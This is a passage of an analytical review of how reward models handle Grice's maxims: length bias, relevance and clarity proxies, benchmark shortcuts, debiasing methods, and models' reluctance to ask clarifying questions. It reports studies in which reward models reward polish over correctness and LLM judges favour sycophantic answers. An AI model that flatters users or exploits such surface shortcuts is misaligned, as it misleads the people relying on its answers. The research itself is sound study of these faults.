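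### Why overcorrection misses the norm

A reward model that penalises length has not learned the maxim of quantity any better than one that rewards length. In the context test, a fixed bonus for length favours the long library answer under both questions and a fixed penalty favours the short one, so each favours the wrong answer to one of the questions.

Ignoring length avoids both errors but teaches the model nothing about quantity. It is a sensible target for Fein and colleagues, who wanted to stop verbosity from outweighing correctness. But to follow the maxim, a model must prefer more or less detail depending on the question. The length-only reward from 2023 can't do this either, because it penalises answers that are too long but uses the same target length *L* for every question in a dataset.

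Length affects reward differently on maths and general prompts, which shows that real reward models are more flexible than a fixed bonus or penalty. The concise and verbose correct solutions could be used to test whether a model takes context into account, by pairing them with two prompts: one from a user who asks only for the result, and one from a struggling pupil who asks for every step. A model that had merely been overcorrected for length bias would choose the concise solution both times.

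### Length and useful information in a shared task

If length were a good measure of useful information, longer instructions should help people or machines complete a task. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies this with a building game played entirely by language models. Three "directors" each see one side of a target structure made of large blocks. A "builder" sees none of these views and places or removes blocks by following the directors' messages. Each move gets a score from 0 to 6 for how well it advances the structure and fits what the directors know. The researchers know exactly what the builder needs, so the game provides a standard for useful information that ordinary chat lacks.

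Across all directors, the length of a message barely correlated with the score of the resulting move (−0.008 with either GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the builder). The correlation could be near zero even if messages of medium length worked best, so VanderHoeven and colleagues also divided the messages into four bands by length. No band was consistently better across the directors. They conclude that short messages fail when they omit something the builder needs and long ones fail when they add noise, problems that a word count can't measure.

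In this analysis, the builder could use a tool to estimate how much each message would advance the structure before choosing one per turn. It may therefore never have acted on many of the bad messages, which would weaken any link between length and success. The study also involved no reward models and no human players. It shows that longer messages are not necessarily more useful, but not how closely length and usefulness are related in conversations with people.

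VanderHoeven and colleagues also wrote down a condition for a message from which the builder can recover everything it needs:

$$\frac{|\text{said} \cap \text{known}|}{|\text{said} \cup (\text{known} \setminus \text{on the board})|} = 1$$

"Said" is the set of facts in the message, "known" is what the director sees in its private view of the target, and "on the board" is what the builder has already built. This ratio depends on the situation, unlike a word count. If a director knows four facts that are not yet on the board and gives two of them, the ratio is 0.5.

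They intend the ratio to penalise padding as well as omission, but some padding raises it. Suppose the same director gives the two useful facts and repeats two true facts about blocks already in place. The top of the fraction rises to 4 and the bottom to 6, so the ratio goes up to 0.67, even though the message is longer and no more useful. So even a definition written to express Grice's maxims can reward extra length, because it is easier to count what a message contains than to decide what its reader needed.

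Breaking the maxims of quality and relation did more damage than sending a long message. Moves succeeded more often when the directors described a block's colour, size and layer accurately. They failed more often when the builder followed a director whose own side was already complete, since that director's instructions were no longer relevant. Giving two instructions in one message, which VanderHoeven and colleagues treat as a breach of manner, made little difference. They rank quality as the most harmful maxim to break, followed by relation, quantity and manner. They base this order on statistical significance, which depends on the amount of data as well as effect size, so it is only a rough guide to which breaches matter most.

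## Do reward models value relevance and clarity or their surface signs?

Length is a surface sign of quantity, and the maxims of relation (relevance) and manner (clarity) have surface signs too. Relevant answers often repeat words from the question, stay on the expected subject and attempt what the user asked for. Clear answers often have headings, lists and bold type. A reward model could learn to reward these signs instead of relevance and clarity themselves.

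### Word overlap and compliance

The simplest stand-in for relevance is word overlap, the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. Because it depends on the prompt as well as the response, it isn't strictly a surface proxy, and it can get part of a context test right. For the question "When does it close today?", overlap correctly favours the short library answer, which shares two of its six words with the question ("it" and "today"), over the long one, which shares two of 37. For "What should I know before I visit?", neither answer shares a word with the question, so the two tie.

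In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested which features reward models rely on, using pairs of responses from *RewardBench* (2024), an early standard test of these models. They compared accuracy on pairs where the better response had more of a feature than the worse one with accuracy on pairs where it had less. A model that relies on the feature should do worse when the better response has less of it.

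| Feature | GRM: more / less | FsfairX: more / less | INF-ORM: more / less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.9% / 89.3% | 95.1% / 77.9% | 96.7% / 95.7% |
| Number of paragraphs | 92.8% / 90.7% | 93.2% / 75.6% | 97.8% / 93.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 94.3% / 85.6% | 90.8% / 71.1% | 97.9% / 90.7% |
| Word overlap | 92.2% / 89.9% | 79.5% / 82.5% | 97.4% / 95.7% |

The gap for overlap is small in all three models, and it is reversed in FsfairX. Part of that reversal may come from length, because adding words to a response usually lowers its overlap, so a model that scores long responses higher will seem to penalize overlap. The two sets of pairs may also differ in difficulty. Still, these models don't seem to reward copied words in place of relevance to any large extent.

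Compliance, or attempting the task instead of refusing it, is a more plausible shortcut. LMArena voters disliked refusals, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models tended to score compliant responses higher on held-out pairs. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, so a model can often recognise one without using the question. But a response that fully complies with a slightly different request is still irrelevant in Grice's sense.

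The Chat Hard part of RewardBench includes cases like this, where responses to subtly different instructions were chosen to fool LLM judges. INF-ORM's overall RewardBench score of 96.6% means it got at least three quarters of Chat Hard right. Strong reward models therefore seem to detect some mismatches between a request and a polished answer.

### When an irrelevant topic becomes a disliked one

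Topic is a harder case. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than their rivals at equal length. After reading the pairs, they concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the winning response suggested a classic black tuxedo, and the losing one urged the user to rent or buy second-hand for environmental reasons. Another user wanted to build a website as a beginner, and a response told them to consider its environmental impact first. Hostility to the environment seemed an unlikely reason for the lower win rate, since 75% of the annotators identified as politically centre or left.

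Irrelevance probably explains only part of the dislike. In a third example, the user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the losing response named environmental concerns. That answers the question, even if other causes matter more. The strength of the dislike also varied with annotators' politics and country, which suggests that some of them were reacting to the topic itself.

A reward model trained on these pairs learns only that the sustainability response usually lost. Suppose it gives *a* points for relevance and *t* points for mentioning sustainability, and every mention in the training data is irrelevant. The relevant response then leads by *a* − *t*. A 34-point drop means the sustainability response wins about 33% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.7 under the Bradley-Terry model. Many combinations of *a* and *t* give that lead, and they all fit the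 training data equally well.

A context test can show whether a reward model rewards relevance or only its surface signs. The test keeps the tuxedo and second-hand answers but changes the question to how to dress for a formal event with the least environmental impact.

| What the model learned | *a* | *t* | Original question | New question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.7 | 0 | Tuxedo leads by 0.7 | Second-hand leads by 0.7 |
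| Dislike of the topic only | 0 | −0.7 | Tuxedo leads by 0.7 | Tuxedo leads by 0.7 |
| Some of each | 0.4 | −0.3 | Tuxedo leads by 0.7 | Second-hand leads by 0.1 |

The model that learned some of each passes, but its narrow lead shows that it still penalises sustainability somewhat. An assistant trained on that score could learn to avoid the topic even when users ask about it. Movva and colleagues warn developers about this kind of generalisation and suggest sampling responses to guard against it, but they didn't test whether it happens. The obvious safeguard is to add pairs in which the user wants to hear about sustainability.

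### What a relevance benchmark measures

The Focus subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025) is meant to test whether reward models prefer on-topic answers. For most prompts in the benchmark, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 1,865 cases across the benchmark's six subsets.

A high score on Focus shows an understanding of relevance only if nothing simpler separates the right answers from the wrong ones. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for simpler differences automatically. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without the labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A second language model checks the code. Statistical tests then keep only the patterns that predict the label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.

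| Subset of RewardBench 2 | Surface patterns that predicted the label |
|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting, which marked the rejected responses |
| Safety | Refusals, above all apologetic ones, which marked the chosen responses |
| Factuality | Markdown headers |
| Math | A teacherly opening, which marked the chosen responses |
| Ties | Length |
| Precise instruction following | None of the 95 candidates |

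In Focus, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or layout rather than particular words. A score that deducted points for length and formatting should therefore beat chance without using the questions. These patterns would help reward models like the recent ones that Fein and colleagues found to penalise verbose maths solutions. A model that favours long answers could do badly on Focus even if it recognised relevance well.

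The result for precise instruction following is more encouraging. These prompts set explicit constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter, so the right answer depends on what the prompt says. But Ravuru and Srivastava caution that their code may be unable to express some surface signals. For RewardBench 2, they also left out patterns that compare texts, so they never checked word overlap between prompt and response. Obeying a constraint is also a narrower skill than answering the question someone meant to ask.

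Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward models, so their analysis shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones reward models use. When they tested two text classifiers on another task, a pattern that raised the odds of a label tenfold had no reliable effect on either classifier.

Developers could fix Focus by turning it into a context test, in which each set of answers gets a second prompt that makes a rejected answer the better one. Balancing length and formatting within the existing pairs would take less work, but it would remove only the shortcuts that someone had thought to look for.

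### Isolating the signs of clarity

Clarity has more visible signs than relevance, so its signs are easier to edit into a response. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited in five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effect of rewriting would appear in both.

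The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. They judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those pairs concerned research on language processing. They then scored all the pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection. The table gives the averages and the effect of a correction they developed.

| Feature added | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it | Models and people disagreed | Change in disagreement after correction, in points (95% interval) |
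|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The figure for length follows from the average disagreement of 39.4% across the five features.

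Jargon and vagueness come closest to what Grice called obscurity. People chose the plainer version about four times in five, while the reward models showed almost no preference. But people favoured lists about as much as the models did, so a reward model that favours lists is predicting human choices correctly, whether or not the lists make anything clearer.

The disagreement rates overstate the reward models' errors, because the annotators also disagreed with one another. On the study's measure of agreement, three people choosing at random between two responses would score 75%. The annotators scored 77% for jargon, 74% for sycophancy and 72% for length, so even an excellent reward model would often differ from their majority vote. The overall preference rates are more reliable evidence because they average over the noise in individual votes.

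The rewrites don't always isolate one feature either. In the printed example of vagueness, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a series of short headed items, so a reward model that favors structure would score the vague one higher regardless of its vagueness. For the structure pairs, the printed instruction for the second rewrite is to remove agreeable language, not structure. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o was given that instruction, those pairs don't isolate structure.

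Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the models' preferences to their training data. When only one of two responses in that data was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models amplify such imbalances, and they report that the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices but −0.12 with people's. But their results for jargon don't show amplification, because the models chose it 47.5% of the time in the test, slightly less often than it was chosen in the training data. The gap between the models' and people's choices on jargon may exist because the people in the test disliked it more than the training labels suggested.

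### Teaching a reward model to dislike jargon

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the same winner. With 500 to 1,000 added pairs for each feature, disagreement fell clearly for jargon and vagueness. The changes for the other three features were within the margin of error, and two of them were increases. Average RewardBench scores stayed about the same. When they corrected for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human rate.

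A reward model could match people's average rate without learning when jargon is appropriate. In the new pairs, the response with added jargon always loses, so the models may simply learn to penalise technical language. Under Miehling and colleagues' version of manner, language should suit the recipient, which will sometimes require technical terms. The study's materials would work well for testing whether models account for context, because GPT-4o wrote the jargon version for a technically proficient audience and the plain version for non-experts, so each should be better for its intended audience. Researchers could attach two questions to each pair, one from a patient and one from a cardiologist, and see whether the preferred version changes.

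In the same study, three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of the pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. Replacing a reward model with an LLM judge of that generation would therefore have introduced a different fault, a preference for sycophancy.

### Style against substance

Another way to study style is to test whether it can outweigh a mistake. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, pairs a correct response with one that has a deliberate error, and varies how polished each looks. The correct response is more polished in the Easy setting, the two match in style in Normal, and the wrong response is more polished in Hard. Shinoda and colleagues report scores for three reward models from the same year.

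| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF-ORM | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters and the highest RewardBench score of the three, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the wrong answer was polished. These results are now dated because developers have since changed how they train reward models, though researchers still use RM-Bench, for example in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). Fein and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can instead penalise elaborate answers, so we shouldn't assume that they fail the Hard setting in the same way.

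Correcting a reward model's bias towards polish can easily reverse it. One method estimates how a model's scores rise with length and subtracts the estimated effect. It raised FsfairX's accuracy on Hard from 49.8% to 80.1% but cut its accuracy on Easy from 88.4% to 59.6%, so the model went from favouring polish to penalising it. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. With GRM, the same correction brought accuracy in all three settings to between about 67% and 70%, so style had little effect. But it did not make GRM better at spotting errors, as accuracy on Normal fell slightly, from 71.5% to 70.2%.

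LMArena faces a similar problem with human voters. In August 2024 its operators introduced style control, which adds differences in length and Markdown formatting to the Bradley-Terry model behind the leaderboard:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (\text{style}_A - \text{style}_B)\big)$$

The β terms are the strengths of the two chatbots, and γ measures how much style affects the votes. The leaderboard ranks chatbots by β alone, as if they all wrote in the same style. This is useful for comparing what chatbots know, but it is a poor way to study manner. If a list makes a route easier to follow, some of the votes it wins are for clarity, and style control removes them along with the votes for decoration.

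RM-Bench has the same limitation. Its pairs test whether style outweighs truth, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can distinguish a clear explanation from a confusing one.

### Freezing the neurons that track style

Shinoda and colleagues developed a correction that works inside the reward model without retraining it. It covers five features that a program can count.

| Feature | How the program measures it |
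|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters |
| Paragraphs | Number of blank lines |
| Overlap | Share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt |
| Exclamation marks | Number of exclamation marks |
| Bold type | Number of double asterisks, which mark bold text in Markdown |

They ran 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and recorded how active each neuron was at the end of the text. For each feature, they picked out the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with it. When the model scores new responses, the correction sets each of those neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples. Those neurons then have the same values for every response, so they can't distinguish one response from another. This is meant to estimate how the model would score two responses that were equal in these five respects.

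In one example, a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. A long response with bold type attributes the change to a made-up "autumn hormone", while a short one gives the correct explanation. FsfairX scored the false answer 0.016 higher than the true one, but with the correction it scored the true answer 0.063 higher.

The average effects are much smaller than that example suggests. The correction changed about 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both models. When the better response had fewer exclamation marks, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2% and GRM's didn't change. When the better response had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell slightly for both models. On the Hard setting of RM-Bench, GRM rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The correction mostly avoids the damage that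 the length method did on the Easy setting, but most of the bias remains.

The method also assumes that a neuron that tracks a surface feature does nothing more valuable. A neuron that responds to paragraph breaks may also carry information about whether the text is in a sensible order. The assumption is riskier for overlap, since a model needs to compare the response with the prompt to judge relevance. It gets some support from the fact that most of the neurons are in the early layers, where Shinoda and colleagues think models process shallow features rather than meaning. The neurons that track overlap in FsfairX are an exception, perhaps because its training data included summaries, which share many words with their prompts.

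### Norms inside the model

The results so far concern the score, but a reward model may represent clarity internally even if its score barely reflects it. Researchers can look for such representations with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built probes for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they froze the reward model and trained a classifier to predict the label from the vector the model uses to compute its score. The labels for all but harmlessness came from HelpSteer.

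For coherence, the quality closest to manner, the probe was right 69.9% of the time on the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B and 67.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the baseline from the same family. Averaged over all six qualities, its accuracy was 79.6% on the reward model and 75.2% on the baseline. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models can capture human preferences, though no model ranked high on every quality.

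The evidence on clarity is thin. With 1,038 test responses, a three-point gap on coherence could be chance. Huo and colleagues also describe the baselines inconsistently, first as models trained on preference data and later in contrast to such models. The accuracies may also be weak evidence of what the probes found. Five reward models from four developers all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if 90.9% of the responses had the same label and the probes always predicted it. Three of those models scored between 72.5% and 72.7% on coherence, possibly for the same reason.

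Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. Reward models with more accurate probes produced better language models, with correlations above 0.8 for each quality. But the reward models were trained on different amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and more data could explain both the more accurate probes and the better language models.

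### Why a norm can be present but barely count

Even a probe that detects a quality perfectly would not show that the quality affects the score. The score is **h**·**w**, where **h** is the reward model's internal vector and **w** is its learned weights. A probe for clarity applies its own weights to the same **h**, but it learns them from clarity labels, so they can differ from **w**.

Suppose **h** has only two entries, one for clarity and one for list formatting, and the reward model's weights on them are 0.1 and 1. A clear answer in prose, (1, 0), scores 0.1, while a muddled list, (0, 1), scores 1. A probe that reads the first entry identifies the clear answer every time, but the reward model scores the muddled list higher.

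More generally, if **c** is the direction in **h** that represents clarity, moving a response a distance δ along **c** changes its score by δ(**c**·**w**). This change is small if **c**·**w** is near zero or if the two responses barely differ along **c**. Both can happen when capable models write the responses, since nearly all the responses are then clear.

Some researchers build reward models in which these weights are visible. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of Llama 3 models as they read ordinary web text. They attached it halfway through the network, discarded the later layers, and trained the model on preference pairs to compute

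$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is how active feature *i* is and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. In the 8-billion-parameter version, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o describes each feature after reading texts that activate it. Unlike the features that Movva and colleagues extracted from response embeddings, these come from a model that has read the prompt as well, so they could in principle represent relevance.

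One feature, which GPT-4o associated with calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.0008. If two responses differ by 100 in that feature's activity, their scores differ by 0.08, which moves the predicted preference from 50% to 52%. A difference of 1 would have almost no effect. The weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the activity, and many small contributions can add up.

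Changing a feature's weight affects only the responses in which that feature is active. Zhang and colleagues used this to shift the model's scores on safety-related responses while leaving others nearly unchanged. Researchers could test how much clarity or relevance counts by setting the weight of a matching feature to zero and seeing which preferences change, but they would first have to find such a feature. The two features that Zhang and colleagues describe in most detail concern calculations and ethics, and an autoencoder trained on web text may not have learned one for whether a reply answers its question.

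## Clarifying questions, acknowledgement and admitted uncertainty

The tests of length, relevance and clarity all score a response before anyone has replied to it, but some useful conversational moves help only after the reply. A clarifying question helps once the user has answered it and received a better response. Admitting uncertainty helps if it leads the user to check a claim they would otherwise have trusted. Annotators who judge these moves before they have helped will tend to undervalue them, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to do the same.

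### Grounding acts

Two speakers' common ground is the knowledge and assumptions they share. In 1989 Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer described how people build it turn by turn, partly through explicit signals such as "I understand". Moves that build common ground are called grounding acts. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues measured three of them in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023).

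- **Clarification** asks about something already said, to avoid a misunderstanding. A student says they are the leader of their class, and the teacher asks whether that is like being head girl.
- **Follow-up** takes what was said as understood and asks for more. Someone says their friends are upset that they are leaving for a new job, and a supporter asks whether they are happy about the job.
- **Acknowledgement** signals understanding, as in "I see". Shaikh and colleagues counted only messages that did nothing else.

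They suggest putting "OK" in front of a question as a quick way to tell the two kinds apart. "OK, do you mean the head girl?" sounds odd, so "Do you mean the head girl?" is probably a clarifying question.

Clarifying questions, acknowledgements and admissions of uncertainty are hard to judge by maxims applied one message at a time. Miehling and colleagues count a clarifying question as relevant when the request is unclear, but neither a clarifying question nor an acknowledgement gives the user any of the information they asked for.

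### Scoring a question after one turn and after two

Suppose a town has two libraries, and a user asks when "the library" opens tomorrow. Assume that 60% of people who ask this mean the central one. A correct answer is worth 1 point, and a wrong one is worth nothing because the user doesn't notice the mistake. Having to answer a clarifying question subtracts 0.1 points, but the assistant then always gets the answer right.

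| What the assistant does | Average score after one turn | Average score after two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the central library's opening time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks which library the user means | 0 | 0.9 |

Guessing which library the user means scores higher than asking a clarifying question after one turn, but lower after two. An annotator may widen the guess's lead after one turn. If they also assume that the user means the central library, they will give the guess full marks, because nothing in the preference pair shows that 40% of users meant the other library.

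Scoring two turns doesn't always favour asking. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right, *d* the loss from a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of answering a question. Guessing then scores 1 − (1 − *p*)*d* and asking scores 1 − *c*, so asking is better when

$$(1-p)\,d > c$$

In the example, *d* is 1. If the assistant names the library in its answer, users can spot a wrong guess and correct it, which might reduce *d* to 0.2. Guessing then scores 0.92, which is better than asking. Guessing is also better if 95% of users mean the central library. A good assistant therefore has to judge how ambiguous the request is and how much harm a mistake would do, but it learns little about that harm from labels based only on the first turn.

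Language models often presume a single reading of an ambiguous request. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is because annotators compare candidates for the next message without answering a clarifying question or seeing what the model does with the answer. They may therefore prefer a complete response that presumes one reading.

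### What the labels favour

The preference data weakly support the same conclusion. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a response's win rate by 7 points, so at equal length the direct response won about 53.5% of the time. Their features depend only on the responses, so this figure averages over unclear requests and clear ones, for which annotators are right to prefer the direct answer.

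The penalty for expressing uncertainty in HH-RLHF was twice as large, at 14 points, but that feature also covers responses that deflect the question, which annotators may dislike more than uncertainty itself. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to avoid all uncertainty instead of learning to give a helpful answer where one is possible. Tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that something like this happens, since adding a hedge to a correct answer made reward models much less likely to prefer it.

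Annotators' preference for caution varies by dataset. In PRISM, where many conversations were about contested subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lowered the win rate by 8 points. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points.

Questions are also less common in the responses that GPT-4 preferred when labeling UltraFeedback. Shaikh and colleagues found a question in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They counted questions of any kind, including rhetorical ones and closing offers of more help.

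### Re-simulating human conversations

Shaikh and colleagues tested whether preference optimisation changes how models use grounding acts. They took 100 conversations between people from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. Each conversation had an expert, such as the teacher. At every point where the expert had spoken, the researchers gave a language model the real conversation up to then, told it to play the expert, and recorded its next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding act, if any, in both the expert's message and the model's.

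This design compares a person and a model at the same point in a conversation. It measures how often each uses an act and how well they agree on when to use it. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level.

On average across the collections, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. The table shows how often experts and models used each act in the emotional-support conversations.

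| Who wrote the message | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B after DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

The two Mistral rows come from an experiment on the cause. Shaikh and colleagues trained this small open model first with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, saving ten versions during each stage. Agreement with people showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell during DPO. Its correlation with the number of DPO steps was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications, an average of −0.79.

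These correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, not how far. For acknowledgements, kappa was 0.27 before DPO and 0.19 after, with overlapping margins of error. Two people compared in the same way averaged only about 0.37, so even a perfect imitation of human habits would score well below 1. Shaikh and colleagues also began DPO from the version with the highest agreement. Some of its lead was probably luck, which would exaggerate the later decline.

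After DPO, Mistral acknowledged more often and asked slightly more clarifying questions, but the timing of its grounding acts matched people's less well.

A second comparison used Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, including HH-RLHF. Models trained with PPO used grounding acts 7.0% less often on average, and their agreement with people fell by 39.0%. The falls for DPO were 12.1% and 42.5%. The decline therefore isn't limited to one algorithm or to labels written by GPT-4. This comparison supports the single-turn argument better than the datasets alone do, because it connects preference optimisation to a change in behaviour. However, it doesn't show that single-turn labels in particular caused the change.

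Telling a model to use more grounding acts only partly fixed the problem. With such instructions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, 1.5 times as often as the human supporters did. Its agreement with them on when to ask follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but agreement on clarifications stayed at about zero, so the model was asking for clarification when people didn't.

### Later measurements

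Shaikh later worked with researchers at Microsoft on *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), which analysed real users' conversations with OpenAI models from WildChat and Bing Chat. It compared them with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the acts.

Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans were the models' users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, against 2% for the models. The figures don't show that a person in the assistant's position would have clarified more often. Human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their messages, though the researchers caution against direct comparison because the conversations differ.

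The larger difference between the models and human assistants is in how often they say too much. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users had to correct the models in 18% of user messages, and human assistants in 3%. This seems to result from guessing, since the model covers several possibilities at once and leaves the user to ask for the one they wanted.

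Misunderstandings also tended to recur. A WildChat user's message had a 12% chance of signalling a misunderstanding at first, but a 30% chance if the user's previous message had signalled one. Early failures may cause later ones, or difficult requests may keep going wrong.

The findings on acknowledgement seem to have reversed between the two studies. In 2023, GPT-3.5 acknowledged far less than people did, while the 2025 analysis found that models acknowledged too much and gave a false sense of understanding. This is at least partly because the definition changed. The later study also counts responses that repeat the user's instruction before carrying it out, such as "I can help you write a story", which the earlier one excluded.

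The low rates in the older logs come from models that are now several generations old, and may not describe current assistants. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before recommending anything, and they cite product documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Miscalibrated habits and impatient users

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, argue most fully that preference training discourages useful questions. A model's conversational prior is its default mix of strategies: answering directly, hedging over several possibilities, asking up to three questions, asking many, or refusing. They think training with human feedback distorts this mix for two reasons. First, annotators can't reliably infer what the original user wanted, and they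 may like long answers more than users do. Second, annotators compare single messages, so an attempted answer looks more helpful than a question, even if the answer is wrong.

The distortion matters only if people often leave out important information. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model labelled more than 23% of them severely under-specified. One user wanted parking near 72nd Street but gave no city. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly.

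They then tested the strategies on film recommendations. A simulated user had up to four requirements but revealed only some of them, and a recommendation's score was the share of requirements it met. Asking scored nothing at the first step, but by the second it scored higher than answering directly, especially when the first message had revealed little. Questions were also the shortest responses, while direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra suggestions.

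One objection to clarifying questions is that many users want an answer right away and would rather correct it than be questioned. Herlihy and colleagues concede much of this. Their simulated users always answered, and truthfully, but real users may leave instead. The researchers also accept that for some people the improvement won't be worth the effort.

Hedging is sometimes better than guessing or asking a clarifying question. In the library example, the assistant could give both opening times in one sentence, without delaying the answer. Hedging works less well as the number of possibilities grows. In the film test, hedging scored below a direct answer at the first step because many of the suggestions didn't fit the user.

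The experiment shows that asking clarifying questions can help, but not why GPT-4 so rarely asked them. Herlihy and colleagues present the link to annotation as a conjecture, and their remedy doesn't involve retraining. They instructed the model to ask about important missing details and otherwise answer directly, which raised scores on vague requests and made little difference on complete ones. The model could evidently recognise a vague request, but by default it didn't ask for the missing details.

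### Labels from simulated future turns

If the problem is that responses are judged too early, developers can wait to judge them until the conversation has continued. Zhang and colleagues did this for factual questions with several possible readings, using datasets in which different annotators had given different correct answers. Each answer stood for one simulated user. If a candidate response was a clarifying question, each user replied to it, the model answered, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. A direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied immediately. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

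They trained three small language models on these labels with DPO and compared them with versions trained on the preferences of Starling, an ordinary reward model that had learned from 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Base model | No preference training | Single-turn reward model | Simulated future turns |
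|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model clearly helped only Llama 2, whereas the future-turn labels helped all three models. But every system in this table always asked a question, so the results concern which question to ask. The future-turn labels relied on the correct answers, which Starling didn't have, so some of the gain may come from that extra information rather than from looking ahead.

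Deciding whether to ask a clarifying question proved harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often at random. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

### Rewards for whole conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea beyond two turns. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* a possible response and *g* the user's goal. The reward for *m* is the average value of the conversations that could follow it:

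$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

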